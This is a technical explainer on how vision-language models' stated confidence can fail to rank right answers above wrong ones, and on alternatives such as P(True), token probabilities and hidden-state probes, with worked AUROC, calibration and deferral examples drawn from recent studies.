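# Stated confidence in vision-language models: why it can rank wrong answers above right ones, and how hidden-state readouts try to replace it

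## What a vision-language model says about its certainty, and what can be read from inside it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and replies in text. A user might upload a photograph of a bowl of soup, ask which dish it is, and get the answer "pho". Developers build VLMs by attaching an image encoder to a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. Researchers test them on everyday photographs, medical scans, financial charts and college exam questions, and VLMs get a good share of these wrong. The wrong answers tend to be as fluent as the right ones, so a user who wants to know which answers to check needs a score for how likely each one is to be right. Cases that score below a threshold can then be deferred to a person or another system.

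The easiest way to get a confidence score from a vision-language model is to add a request for one, between 0 and 100%, to the prompt. The number the model writes is its stated confidence, which much of the literature calls verbalized confidence. In some tests this number has no relation to whether the answer is right, and in others it is higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Researchers have therefore looked for replacements inside the model, in the same computation that produces the stated number.

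### From a photograph to an answer

LLaVA-NeXT-13B is one of five open-weight VLMs (models whose parameters anyone can download) that Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) compared in *Grounded or Guessing?* If it is given the soup photograph, its image encoder takes a view of 336 by 336 pixels and divides it into 576 squares (24 × 24), each 14 pixels wide. After 24 layers, the encoder has a vector of 1,024 numbers for each square. A small connecting network converts each vector into an image token, a vector of 5,120 numbers, which is the width the language model uses.

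To put the question in the same form as the image, software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of 5,120 numbers for each. The image tokens go in front, and the language model passes the whole row of vectors through 40 layers. Each layer adds information to every vector from the vectors before it, then transforms each vector separately. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state.

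The last token of the prompt comes after everything else, so its hidden state, a vector, can draw on the whole image and the whole question. After the final layer, the model multiplies this vector by a large matrix to get one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities are the output distribution, which might put 0.7 on the first piece of "pho" and 0.1 on "ramen". Greedy decoding, the simplest rule for choosing a token, takes the most probable one, appends it to the row of tokens and runs the model again. The tokens added before this loop stops form the written answer.

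Image tokens in the input may not affect the answer. A model can, for example, get the colour of a banana right from the words alone. Khanmohammadi and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the distribution of answers hardly changed when researchers replaced the image with a blank one.

### Four places to take a score

Stated confidence is read from the model's text, at the end of this path. Khanmohammadi and colleagues obtain it with a second query, which repeats the question and the model's answer, asks how likely the answer is to be correct and prescribes a format for the percentage. A script finds the number in the reply and divides it by 100. Ferdous (2026) instead got the answer and the number in a single reply, in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, a single-author preprint on food photographs. With SmolVLM, one of the two models in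 that study, the best of three prompt templates produced a usable number on only one of five trial items, because the model otherwise just named the dish.

P(True), the probability of "true", also takes a second query but does without a written number. Khanmohammadi and colleagues feed the photograph, the question and the model's own answer back in, ask whether the answer is correct, and offer two replies, A for no and B for yes. Then they take the logits $\ell$ of the two letters and compute

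$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}.$$

With logits of 2 for yes and 1 for no, P(True) is 0.73. The model would print the same reply at 0.73 as at 0.99, so the score gives more information than the reply.

Token probability needs no second query at all. While the model writes its answer, the software keeps the probability that each emitted token had in the output distribution. Ferdous averages these over the $T$ tokens of the answer:

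$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at step $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it, and $x$ the image and prompt. If "pho" takes two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.7, the score is 0.8. Multiplying them would give 0.63, and the product would shrink further with every token, so that long answers would look doubtful merely for being long.

Even the average token probability measures uncertainty over ways of wording a claim, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. "Pho", "beef noodle soup" and "Vietnamese soup" may each get a low probability because they share it, although all are acceptable answers. A false sentence can also get a high probability. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", where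 every word follows naturally from the last. Ferdous used multiple-choice questions, which remove much of the paraphrase problem, so good results for token probability there may not carry over to free-form answers.

The remaining score comes from the model's hidden states, which are computed before the output distribution. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input and gives the probability that the answer is right. Researchers train it on past answers they have marked right or wrong, and leave the VLM itself unchanged. They have to choose which token's hidden state to use. At the last token of the prompt, the model has not written anything yet, so a system could pass a doubtful case to a person without generating an answer. At the last token of the answer, the hidden state also reflects what the model wrote. Khanmohammadi and colleagues keep the image and question in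 the input when they use the answer's last token, since a reply such as "red" is neither right nor wrong by itself.

| Score | Where it comes from | Extra work per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The written text | None, or a second query | Text in and text out |
| P(True) | Output distribution after a second query | One more query, one token long | Logits or token probabilities |
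| Token probability | Output distribution during the answer | None | Token probabilities |
| Probe | Hidden state at a chosen token | One run of a small classifier, trained beforehand on marked answers | Hidden states |

The last column determines which methods most users can use. Some companies that sell closed models return token probabilities, and others return only text. They don't return hidden states, so customers of GPT-4V, Claude or Gemini cannot run a probe on them, however well probes work on open models. Ferdous notes that an earlier study of degraded images, on three proprietary VLMs, relied on stated confidence because there were no token probabilities available for comparison. With text-only access, users can ask the same question ten times and count how often each answer comes back. This takes ten queries and gives probabilities in steps of a tenth.

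### The written number is more text

When a prompt asks for a confidence, the model generates it with the same loop that wrote "pho". The row of vectors now contains the image, the question, the answer and perhaps the word "Confidence". The model computes a hidden state for the last token and an output distribution, and the decoding rule picks a token, in this case a numeral. The software does not look up P(True) or the token probability and print it. The final step also loses some information. If the distribution puts 0.6 on "90" for one photograph and 0.4 for another, with the rest spread thinly over lower numbers, greedy decoding prints 90 both times.

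Ordinary training gives no reason to expect a model's stated confidence to match its chance of being right. Pretraining rewards the model for giving high probability to the next token of existing text, most of it written by people. Later training pushes it towards replies that people prefer. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) observe that this encourages the model to concentrate probability on the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer occurs. Neither stage compares a written "90%" with how often such answers are correct. Xiong and colleagues found that language models mostly wrote values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. They suggested that the models may be imitating how people talk about confidence, which is a plausible guess.

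The number can still be informative. It comes from hidden states that may well hold evidence about the answer, and developers can train the model directly to make the number reflect that evidence. Lin and colleagues did this with GPT-3 on arithmetic. They labelled roughly 10,000 questions with the model's actual success rate on each type of question, then trained the model to write the label. The numbers stayed moderately calibrated on new types of question, but the model seemed to write only percentages that had appeared in training, as one would expect of learned text. For VLMs, *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) has the model write one confidence after describing the image and another after its reasoning, and rewards numbers that fit the outcome. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, so 0.9 for the image and 0.3 for the reasoning give 0.45.

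In the preprint *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether calibration training ties a model's stated confidence to the particular answer it gives. On image-based mathematics questions, they swapped the answer that precedes the confidence number for a different one. Two conflicting answers cannot both have a 90% chance of being right, so a number that tracked correctness should usually change. The distribution over possible numbers stayed nearly the same in 58 to 72% of comparisons for Qwen3-VL-4B, and in 78 to 89% for the version with calibration training. Swapping the reasoning had more effect, especially in the model without calibration training, so the number does depend partly on the text before it. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could look well calibrated by learning how often it succeeds on questions of a given difficulty. Such a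 number would still help separate hard questions from easy ones, but it would miss a mistake on an easy question.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model can be well calibrated but lack discrimination, the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 90 right, its calibration is perfect, because its stated confidence equals the share of right answers. But nobody can use that confidence to find the ten mistakes, because it is the same for every answer. Deferring answers that fall below a threshold doesn't help, since a threshold of 80% defers none of them and a threshold of 95% defers them all.

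The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

with $n_b$ of the $N$ answers in bin $b$. The constant 90% has an ECE of 0. Now give the same 100 answers a different score, 60% for each right one and 50% for each wrong one. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41, which is terrible, and yet a threshold of 55% catches every mistake. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It gives 0.5 to the constant, the value for pure chance, and 1 to the second score.

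Real models come close to stating the same confidence every time. In Ferdous's tests, Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence was between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. On clean photographs, it got 99 of 100 answers right, so its stated confidence looked reasonably well calibrated, but the AUROC was 0.49, against 0.92 for token probability. Both AUROCs depend on a single wrong answer, so they illustrate how a model can look well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, but they are not reliable measurements of the problem. On photographs that Ferdous had shrunk and re-enlarged, the model made about eight errors and the AUROCs were similar, at 0.50 for stated confidence and 0.95 for token probability.

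Deferral depends more on discrimination than on calibration, because poor calibration can often be repaired by rescaling the scores using a set of answers marked right or wrong. Ferdous did this and cut the ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002, but the same rescaling worsened it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe low light. There, accuracy had collapsed while stated confidence had barely changed, and rescaling a nearly constant score only produces another nearly constant score.

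### Early work, 2022 to 2024

The four scores come from research on text-only language models that are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced P(True) and found it poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt and much better with them. They also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. This score, P(I Know), involved retraining the whole model, whereas recent VLM studies use the name for a probe on an unchanged model. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, left the model unchanged. Their classifier, SAPLMA, used hidden states to sort true statements from false ones with 71 to 83% average accuracy on topics absent from its training, while asking the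 model directly was at most 52% accurate. Two studies from the same year apparently disagreed about stated confidence. Tian and colleagues found it typically better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, which they had to estimate from ten samples per question, while Xiong and colleagues found it badly overconfident and weak at picking out errors. Much of the conflict comes from what each group compared. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-4's stated confidence in Tian and colleagues' basic set-up had a calibration error of 0.350, which was better than the 0.445 for the sampled probabilities but still very bad. Xiong and colleagues also reported that access to the model's probabilities helped little at the time, raising AUROC only from 0.522 to 0.605.

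## What AUROC measures, and what a value below one half means

With $s_R$ for the score of a randomly chosen right answer and $s_W$ for that of a randomly chosen wrong one, the definition of AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_R > s_W) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_R = s_W).$$

AUROC compares the score of every right answer with the score of every wrong one. Each pair counts as 1 if the right answer has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise. The AUROC is the average over all pairs.

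Suppose a VLM answers ten questions, gets six right, and states these confidences:

- right answers: 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.80, 0.80
- wrong answers: 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90

That makes 6 × 4 = 24 pairs. The right answer at 0.95 ties with two wrong answers and beats the other two, which scores 3 points. Each of the three at 0.90 loses twice and ties twice, for 1 point. The two at 0.80 lose every comparison. The total is 6 points out of 24, so the AUROC is 0.25.

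AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, start with a threshold so high that no answer passes, lower it step by step, and plot the share of right answers that pass against the share of wrong ones. In the example, one of the six right answers and two of the four wrong ones pass at a threshold of 0.95. At 0.90, four of the six right answers and all four wrong ones pass, and at 0.80 everything passes. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 1/24 + 5/24, which is 0.25 again.

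*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists. In its example, one reader rated 109 CT scans on a five-point scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal", and the area under the curve was 0.893. A VLM that only states confidences of 80, 85, 90, 95 or 100 produces similar data.

### Reading a score backwards

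Stated confidence on the ten answers above does worse than a constant score, which has an AUROC of 0.5. The model stated more confidence in the wrong answer in 14 of the 24 pairs and more in the right answer in only two. If we use 1 minus the stated confidence as the score, the right answer scores higher in those 14 pairs and the eight ties remain, so the AUROC becomes 18/24, or 0.75. Reversing a score always changes its AUROC from $A$ to $1 - A$. A score with an AUROC of 0.25 is therefore as useful as one with 0.75, as long as the user knows to reverse it.

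Knowing that in advance is hard. In the preprint Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, measured stated confidence on six sets of multiple-choice questions about images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the AUROC was below one half on three of them and above it on the other three:

| Question set | AUROC of stated confidence | After reversal |
|---|---|---|
| ConBench | 0.359 | 0.641 |
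| MMStar | 0.439 | 0.561 |
| MMBench | 0.459 | 0.541 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 0.570 | 0.430 |
| ScienceQA | 0.692 | 0.308 |
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 0.720 | 0.280 |

Reversing the score based on the ConBench result alone would have made it much worse on MMMU-Pro. A total loss of self-assessment would give an AUROC of 0.5, so Dang and colleagues are wrong to call the ConBench value "a total loss of self-assessment capacity". They also found inversion in token probabilities. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL2.5-4B had an AUROC of 0.316 for token probability and 0.777 for stated confidence.

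Text-only models can also have an AUROC below one half. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) used P(True) to score the multiple-choice answers of five small language models. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama's AUROC was 0.363 with P(True), compared with 0.562 for a score based on the likelihood of the chosen option. Reversing the P(True) ranking would have raised its AUROC to 0.637, above that of the likelihood score. But the decision to reverse it would have been made after seeing which answers were correct, and only new questions could show whether the reversal still helps.

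Which scores perform best can also depend on the model. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Realistic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, tested eight scores on the same 4,000 recommendation tasks with two language models, and the order from best to worst differed between the models. So anyone who reports that stated confidence is inverted should name the model and the questions. A change in which answers are common can be enough to move AUROC from one side of one half to the other, as the later section on medical images explains.

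### Why rescaling leaves the ranking alone

AUROC depends only on which score in each pair is higher. A strictly increasing rescaling, meaning any formula that always turns a higher score into a higher score, preserves every one of those comparisons and so leaves AUROC exactly as it was. Platt scaling is a common choice. It takes a confidence $c$ and computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a c + b)}},$$

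with $a$ and $b$ fitted to answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Temperature scaling has a single setting, $T$. Applied to a confidence, it divides the log-odds $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$ by $T$ and converts the result back to a probability.

Such a formula can still greatly reduce ECE. If a model states 90% every time and is right 60% of the time, mapping 90% to 60% lowers the ECE from 0.3 to zero but leaves the AUROC at 0.5.

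The preprint Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, reports this on real data. It covers eight open-weight VLMs from three families, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on three sets of questions about medical images. The researchers fitted Platt scaling on one part of the questions and tested it on another, five times over. Averaged over the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed-ended questions, such as yes-or-no ones, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones. The AUROCs did not move:

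| Model | Closed-ended, before and after | Open-ended, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.600 | 0.710 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.522 | 0.614 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.558 | 0.603 |

The drop in ECE slightly overstates the improvement, because most of an overconfident model's answers fall into a few bins. With bins that each hold the same number of answers, the error on closed-ended questions fell from 0.243 to 0.109. For InternVL3-8B on closed-ended questions, where the AUROC is close to chance, a good ECE mostly means that every answer now has a confidence score near the model's average accuracy.

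Byun and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. Its flat steps can turn different scores into ties, which can change the AUROC, but the AUROCs in this table shifted by at most 0.006. To improve the ranking substantially, they had to add information. They generated ten answers from the original image and ten from a slightly altered one, used them to estimate how poorly the image supported the answer, and combined that estimate with the stated confidence. On open-ended questions, the AUROC of InternVL3-8B rose from 0.614 to 0.742. On closed-ended questions the added estimate helped little, and the AUROC of LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell from 0.558 to 0.547.

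Platt scaling is increasing only if the fitted $a$ is positive. On data where wrong answers have the higher confidence, an unrestricted fit will normally give a negative $a$, which reverses the ranking. Dang and colleagues prevent this by requiring every weight in their combined score to be zero or more. This constraint is sensible if the inversion is an accident of one question set, but it also stops their method from using an inverted score where the inversion is real.

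Temperature scaling can also change AUROC when a developer applies it to the probabilities of all the answer options and then takes the largest as the confidence. Suppose one question has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 on two options, and another has 0.5 on one option and 0.1 on each of five others. With $T = 0.5$, which sharpens the probabilities, the top values become 0.69 and 0.83, so the second question now ranks above the first.

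*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that AUROC is less useful for deployment because a model can inflate all its confidences equally without changing its AUROC. That is fair if a person reads a stated confidence and acts on it, but deferral depends mainly on the ranking.

### How precise the value is

The standard error of an AUROC is roughly how far the value from one sample tends to lie from the value that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give. For an AUROC of $\theta$ from $n_R$ right and $n_W$ wrong answers, Hanley and McNeil give

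$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta) + (n_R - 1)(Q_1 - \theta^2) + (n_W - 1)(Q_2 - \theta^2)}{n_R\, n_W}}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random right answers both outscore a random wrong one, and $Q_2$ the chance that one random right answer outscores two wrong ones. Both can be estimated from the AUROC alone:

$$Q_1 = \frac{\theta}{2-\theta}, \qquad Q_2 = \frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}.$$

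These shortcuts assume that the scores follow exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil tried other shapes and found that the standard error hardly changed.

For an AUROC of 0.39 from 50 right and 50 wrong answers, $\theta^2$ is 0.1521, $Q_1$ is 0.39/1.61 = 0.2422 and $Q_2$ is 0.3042/1.39 = 0.2188. The three terms in the numerator are 0.238, 49 × 0.0901 = 4.417 and 49 × 0.0667 = 3.271, and they sum to 7.925. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.056.

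A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.28 to 0.50, so an AUROC of 0.39 on a hundred answers is only borderline evidence that the score is inverted. Studies that test many conditions need even more caution, because a useless score tested in forty conditions of this size should fall below about 0.39 about once by chance.

The total number of questions can be misleading, because the smaller of the two groups sets the precision. For the same AUROC of 0.39, the formula gives:

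| Right answers | Wrong answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.056 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.099 |
| 900 | 10 | 0.095 |
| 90 | 20 | 0.073 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.303 |

Ten more wrong answers make the AUROC estimate much more precise, while ten times as many right answers barely improve it. AUROC is therefore hard to estimate for accurate models, which make few mistakes. The last row matches Ferdous's clean photographs, with one error in a hundred. The ten-answer example that opened this section has a standard error of about 0.17, so its AUROC of 0.25 could easily be due to chance as well. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study of automated grading, marks any AUROC with fewer than five cases in the smaller group as based on too few to interpret, and even five is a very low threshold.

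The formula also assumes that there are no ties, but stated confidence has many, and ties tend to make the formula overestimate the error. For example, a constant score has an AUROC of 0.5 in every sample, so its standard error is zero, but the formula gives 0.058 for 50 right and 50 wrong answers. A bootstrap avoids the assumption. Phalod resampled the questions 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, recomputed the AUROCs each time and took the range that held the middle 95% of results. He applied this to the difference between the AUROCs of two scores on the same questions, which is usually more precise than comparing two separate intervals.

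### Ties, missing numbers and wrong labels

Some published formulas, including the one in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, leave out the half point for ties. This makes no difference when every answer has a different score, but it lowers the AUROC for the ten answers above from 0.25 to 2/24, or 0.08, and the AUROC of a constant score from 0.5 to 0. A program that sorts the ten answers and breaks ties by their order in the file could return anything from 0.08 to 0.42. Byun and colleagues say that they give tied answers the same threshold, which is equivalent to counting ties as half. If a study of stated confidence doesn't report how it handled ties, a low AUROC may be partly an artefact of the method used.

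Models also sometimes fail to write a usable number. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a preprint on text-only models, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked small models 500 questions per condition and counted the replies that contained a readable confidence. Under one prompt wording, Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence in only 0.2%, 0.6% and 4.6% of replies on three sets of questions. It usually did far better under most other wordings. Averaging over all conditions would give a rate of 60 to 70% and hide these failures, so they excluded every condition with a rate below 80%.

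Dropping unreadable replies limits the AUROC to questions on which the model followed the format. Filling in the missing values instead can distort the AUROC. Dang and colleagues assign 50 out of 100 to a missing confidence. Suppose a model writes 90 whenever it writes a number, but omits the number on 30% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones. The numbers it writes are the same for right and wrong answers, so their AUROC is 0.5. Filling the gaps with 50 lowers the AUROC to 0.40, because right answers get the low value more often. Some of the inversions in their table could come from this rule, so any AUROC below one half should be reported with the share of missing numbers among right answers and among wrong ones.

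The labels "right" and "wrong" may be mistaken too, especially for free-form answers that a program or another model marks. If each label has the same chance $p$ of being flipped, regardless of the score, then by the derivation of Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1 - 2p) + p.$$

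With 10% of labels flipped, an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74. The formula is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common. If 90% of answers are right, flipping 10% of the labels makes half of the answers marked wrong actually right, and 0.80 drops to about 0.65. In both cases, random labeling errors move the AUROC closer to 0.5 but, on average, not past it.

Mistakes in marking answers right or wrong can push AUROC up or down if they are correlated with the confidence score. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of marking answers, across four language models and four question sets. Several of the seven measure word overlap with a reference answer, and some of these mark long answers down even when they are correct. A score that multiplies token probabilities also falls as answers get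 longer, so it seems to detect errors when both the score and the marks partly reflect length. On 450 answers that people had also marked, grading by another language model agreed best with the human verdicts. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a score based on average token probability was among the top three in 12.5% of their tests with their reference labels, and in 44% when they picked the labels that favored it most. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this problem, because a program can check the chosen letter.

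Pooling easy and hard questions can move the AUROC away from 0.5 even when stated confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers within either group. For example, a model might get 90 of 100 easy questions right while always stating 95% confidence, and 50 of 100 hard ones right while always stating 85%. Within each group every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. The pooled set has 140 right and 60 wrong answers and an AUROC of 0.74, entirely because the model states higher confidence on the easy group. If it states 95% on the hard questions and 85% on the easy ones, the pooled value is 0.26. The confidence scores in the first case might still be useful to someone who sends both kinds of question, but a hospital that sends only hard ones would get nothing from them, because every answer would have the same score. A later section returns to the difference between ranking across questions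 and ranking answers to the same question.

### From ranking to deferral

Even a precisely estimated AUROC doesn't show how many cases a system can safely handle alone. Hanley and McNeil point out that the area doesn't account for how common each kind of case is in practice, or how serious one kind of error is compared with the other. It also averages over all thresholds, whereas a deployed system uses one.

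A risk-coverage curve relates more directly to the decision to keep or defer an answer. Coverage is the share of answers the system keeps, and risk is the share of those that are wrong. The curve plots risk against coverage as the system keeps more answers, starting with the most confident. For the ten answers at the start, a threshold of 0.95 gives a coverage of 30% and a risk of 67%. At 0.90 the coverage is 80% and the risk is 50%, and with no threshold the risk is 40%. Deferring the least confident answers raises the risk, which is what an AUROC below one half means in practice.

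The area under this curve, AURC, summarizes it in one number, and lower is better. For Qwen2.5-7B on a set of difficult science questions, Phalod found that the model's check of its own answers had an AURC of 0.143, compared with 0.364 for the likelihood score. AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the ranking, so it can be used to compare scores fairly only when they are for the same answers.

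Coverage at a fixed error budget is easier to interpret. It is the largest share of answers a system can keep while the error rate among them stays within a limit, such as 10%. Two scores with the same AUROC can give very different coverage. Suppose a system gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers. Score X gives a high value to 30 of the right answers and one lower value to everything else. Score Y gives a low value to 30 of the wrong answers and one higher value to everything else. Both have an AUROC of 0.80. With a budget of 10%, the system can keep 30 answers using X, all of them right, but none using Y, because 20 of the 70 answers in Y's upper group are wrong. With a budget of 30%, it can keep 70 answers using Y and still only 30 using X.

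The risk-coverage curve depends on the model's accuracy as much as on how well its confidence scores rank answers. A model that is right 95% of the time can answer every question within a 5% error budget without using confidence scores. Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't change the curve or AUROC, but the threshold has to be rescaled in the same way.

Stated confidence has another handicap here, because a system can only set its threshold between values the model actually writes. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) tested the text-only model Qwen3-32B on classifying the sentiment of short texts. The model used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers got exactly 95%. Rejecting 23.6% of the answers left an accuracy of 97.9%, just short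 of the 98% needed for a 2% error budget, and the next available threshold rejected 39.7%.

Merdjanovska and colleagues then replaced each written digit with the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. This produced at least 630 distinct values on each of their four datasets, and meeting the budget now required rejecting only 28.1% of answers. Yet average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so it barely reflected the practical gain. By their figures, randomly rejecting some of the answers tied at the threshold would also have met the budget on average, with about 26% of answers rejected overall. Random rejection may be acceptable for film reviews, but it would be hard to defend for medical scans.

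Summary figures hide the problem if they are calculated as though the missing thresholds existed. Merdjanovska and colleagues computed the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate in two ways, with straight lines between the available thresholds and with steps. One of their five methods was to ask the model four times and count how often each answer came back, so it had very few distinct values. It ranked first with straight lines, at 0.808, and last with steps, at 0.683.

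## Asking models how sure they are: tests on text and on photographs

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, claim that language models report their highest confidence when they are making things up. They asked models from four text-only families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) "How confident are you in this answer?" and report AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36. The preprint doesn't support extending this result to ordinary mistakes, mainly because of the kind of question it covers. It therefore doesn't show that users should trust a model more when it expresses doubt.

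### What the reversed scores measure

Mason and Anand don't say how many questions produced these AUROCs, what scale the models used for their confidence, or how they labelled the replies. The number of questions matters because, by Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUROC of 0.36 would be 3.6 standard errors below 0.5 with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, but only about one standard error below it with ten of each.

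They document their main experiment much better. They put 200 questions to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 800 replies. The reversed scores may not come from this experiment, since the text features they recorded in it were length, hedging phrases and refusals, with no stated confidence among them. But it shows what kind of question they had in mind:

| Kind of question | Number | Honest reply |
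|---|---|---|
| Geography, science, history, mathematics | 80 | The answer |
| True but implausible facts, such as the cube shape of wombat droppings | 20 | The answer |
| Invented people and papers | 25 | Decline |
| Invented historical events | 25 | Decline |
| The future, private matters, impossible things | 25 | Decline |
| Invented citations | 25 | Decline |

Half of the questions have no answer, and 75 of them name something that doesn't exist. A model gets those wrong by making up a syndrome's symptoms or a paper's findings. Calling a bowl of pho "ramen" is a different mistake, because a right answer exists and the model picked another. A confidence score might still detect this kind of mistake even if it can't detect made-up answers.

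The labels are also a problem, because in this experiment Mason and Anand computed AUROC by comparing answerable questions with unanswerable ones, whatever the model replied. Suppose a model says with 95% confidence that an invented syndrome doesn't exist. The reply is right, but under this labelling its high confidence lowers the AUROC. At least 206 of the 400 replies to unanswerable questions were right, since the models got 606 of all 800 questions right (75.8%) and at most 400 of those were answerable. If the test of stated confidence used the same labels, part of the reversal could come from models that were rightly sure that something didn't exist. Confident fabrication probably contributes as well, since Mason and Anand describe confidence as highest on plausible inventions and lower on questions about the future.

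They also tried two other scores on the 800 replies. Length had an AUROC of 0.63, because fabrications tended to be longer than true answers. They had already balanced the lengths of right and wrong replies within each kind of question, so length might do better on questions taken as they come. The other score was entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens $v$ at step $t$:

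$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v).$$

If the model puts 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another, the entropy is 0.33, while an even split between two tokens gives 0.69. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.757 when results from the four models were pooled.

Mason and Anand estimated the practical value of this by supposing that someone checks a fixed share of the replies and replaces any fabrication with a refusal to answer. The table shows the resulting accuracy. The row for random checking was calculated for this report from the share of replies that were wrong (24.2%).

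| How the checker chooses replies | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 78.2% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| By length | 79.2% | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| By entropy | 81.7% | 86.7% | 90.2% |
| By entropy, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

Counting words achieves more than half of entropy's gain over random checking when the checker can check 30% of the answers, but a much smaller share at 10%.

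The lookup is there because entropy apparently reverses on citations. A model can write "Smith et al., 2024" fluently even if no such paper exists, while a real reference needs specific details, over which the model spreads its probability more widely. Mason and Anand give no AUROC for this reversal, and their list of questions includes 25 invented citations but no real ones for comparison. Refusals are also a problem, because a model trained to say "I don't know" produces those words with as little entropy as a familiar fact. The general direction is unclear too, since one figure caption describes fabrications as high in entropy and another describes them as lower in entropy than answers to knowable questions.

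### Whether text alone can reveal a fabrication

Mason and Anand argue that better prompts can't solve the problem, because a reader who sees only text doesn't get the information needed to spot a fabrication. Their example is a question about what a Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study of mitochondrial decay. In world A the study exists, and an honest model should report its conclusion. In world B it doesn't, and an honest model should decline. The model receives only the question, so its probability $\pi(r \mid q)$ of giving reply $r$ to question $q$ is the same in both worlds. To be honest in both, with a margin of error $\varepsilon$, it would need

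$$\pi(\text{conclusion} \mid q) \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \pi(\text{decline} \mid q) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

These add up to at least $2(1-\varepsilon)$, which is more than 1 whenever $\varepsilon$ is below one half, so no model can do it.

A second theorem assumes the model can look things up, which moves the difficulty to training. A supervisor without the resources to check a reply sees the same text whether it is true or invented, and gives it the same reward. The model therefore can't learn to treat the two cases differently, even if more supervisors read the same text.

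Mason and Anand used the proof assistant Lean to check that their results follow from their definitions. They acknowledge that their argument that those definitions fit real models is informal, and I think it is weak. The first theorem keeps the model fixed and changes the world around it. But the training data in world A may include Dr. Yamamoto's study, which can't appear in the training data in world B. Ranking answers by confidence also involves comparing different questions in the same world, such as one about the capital of France and one about an invented syndrome. The theorem doesn't rule out telling those apart.

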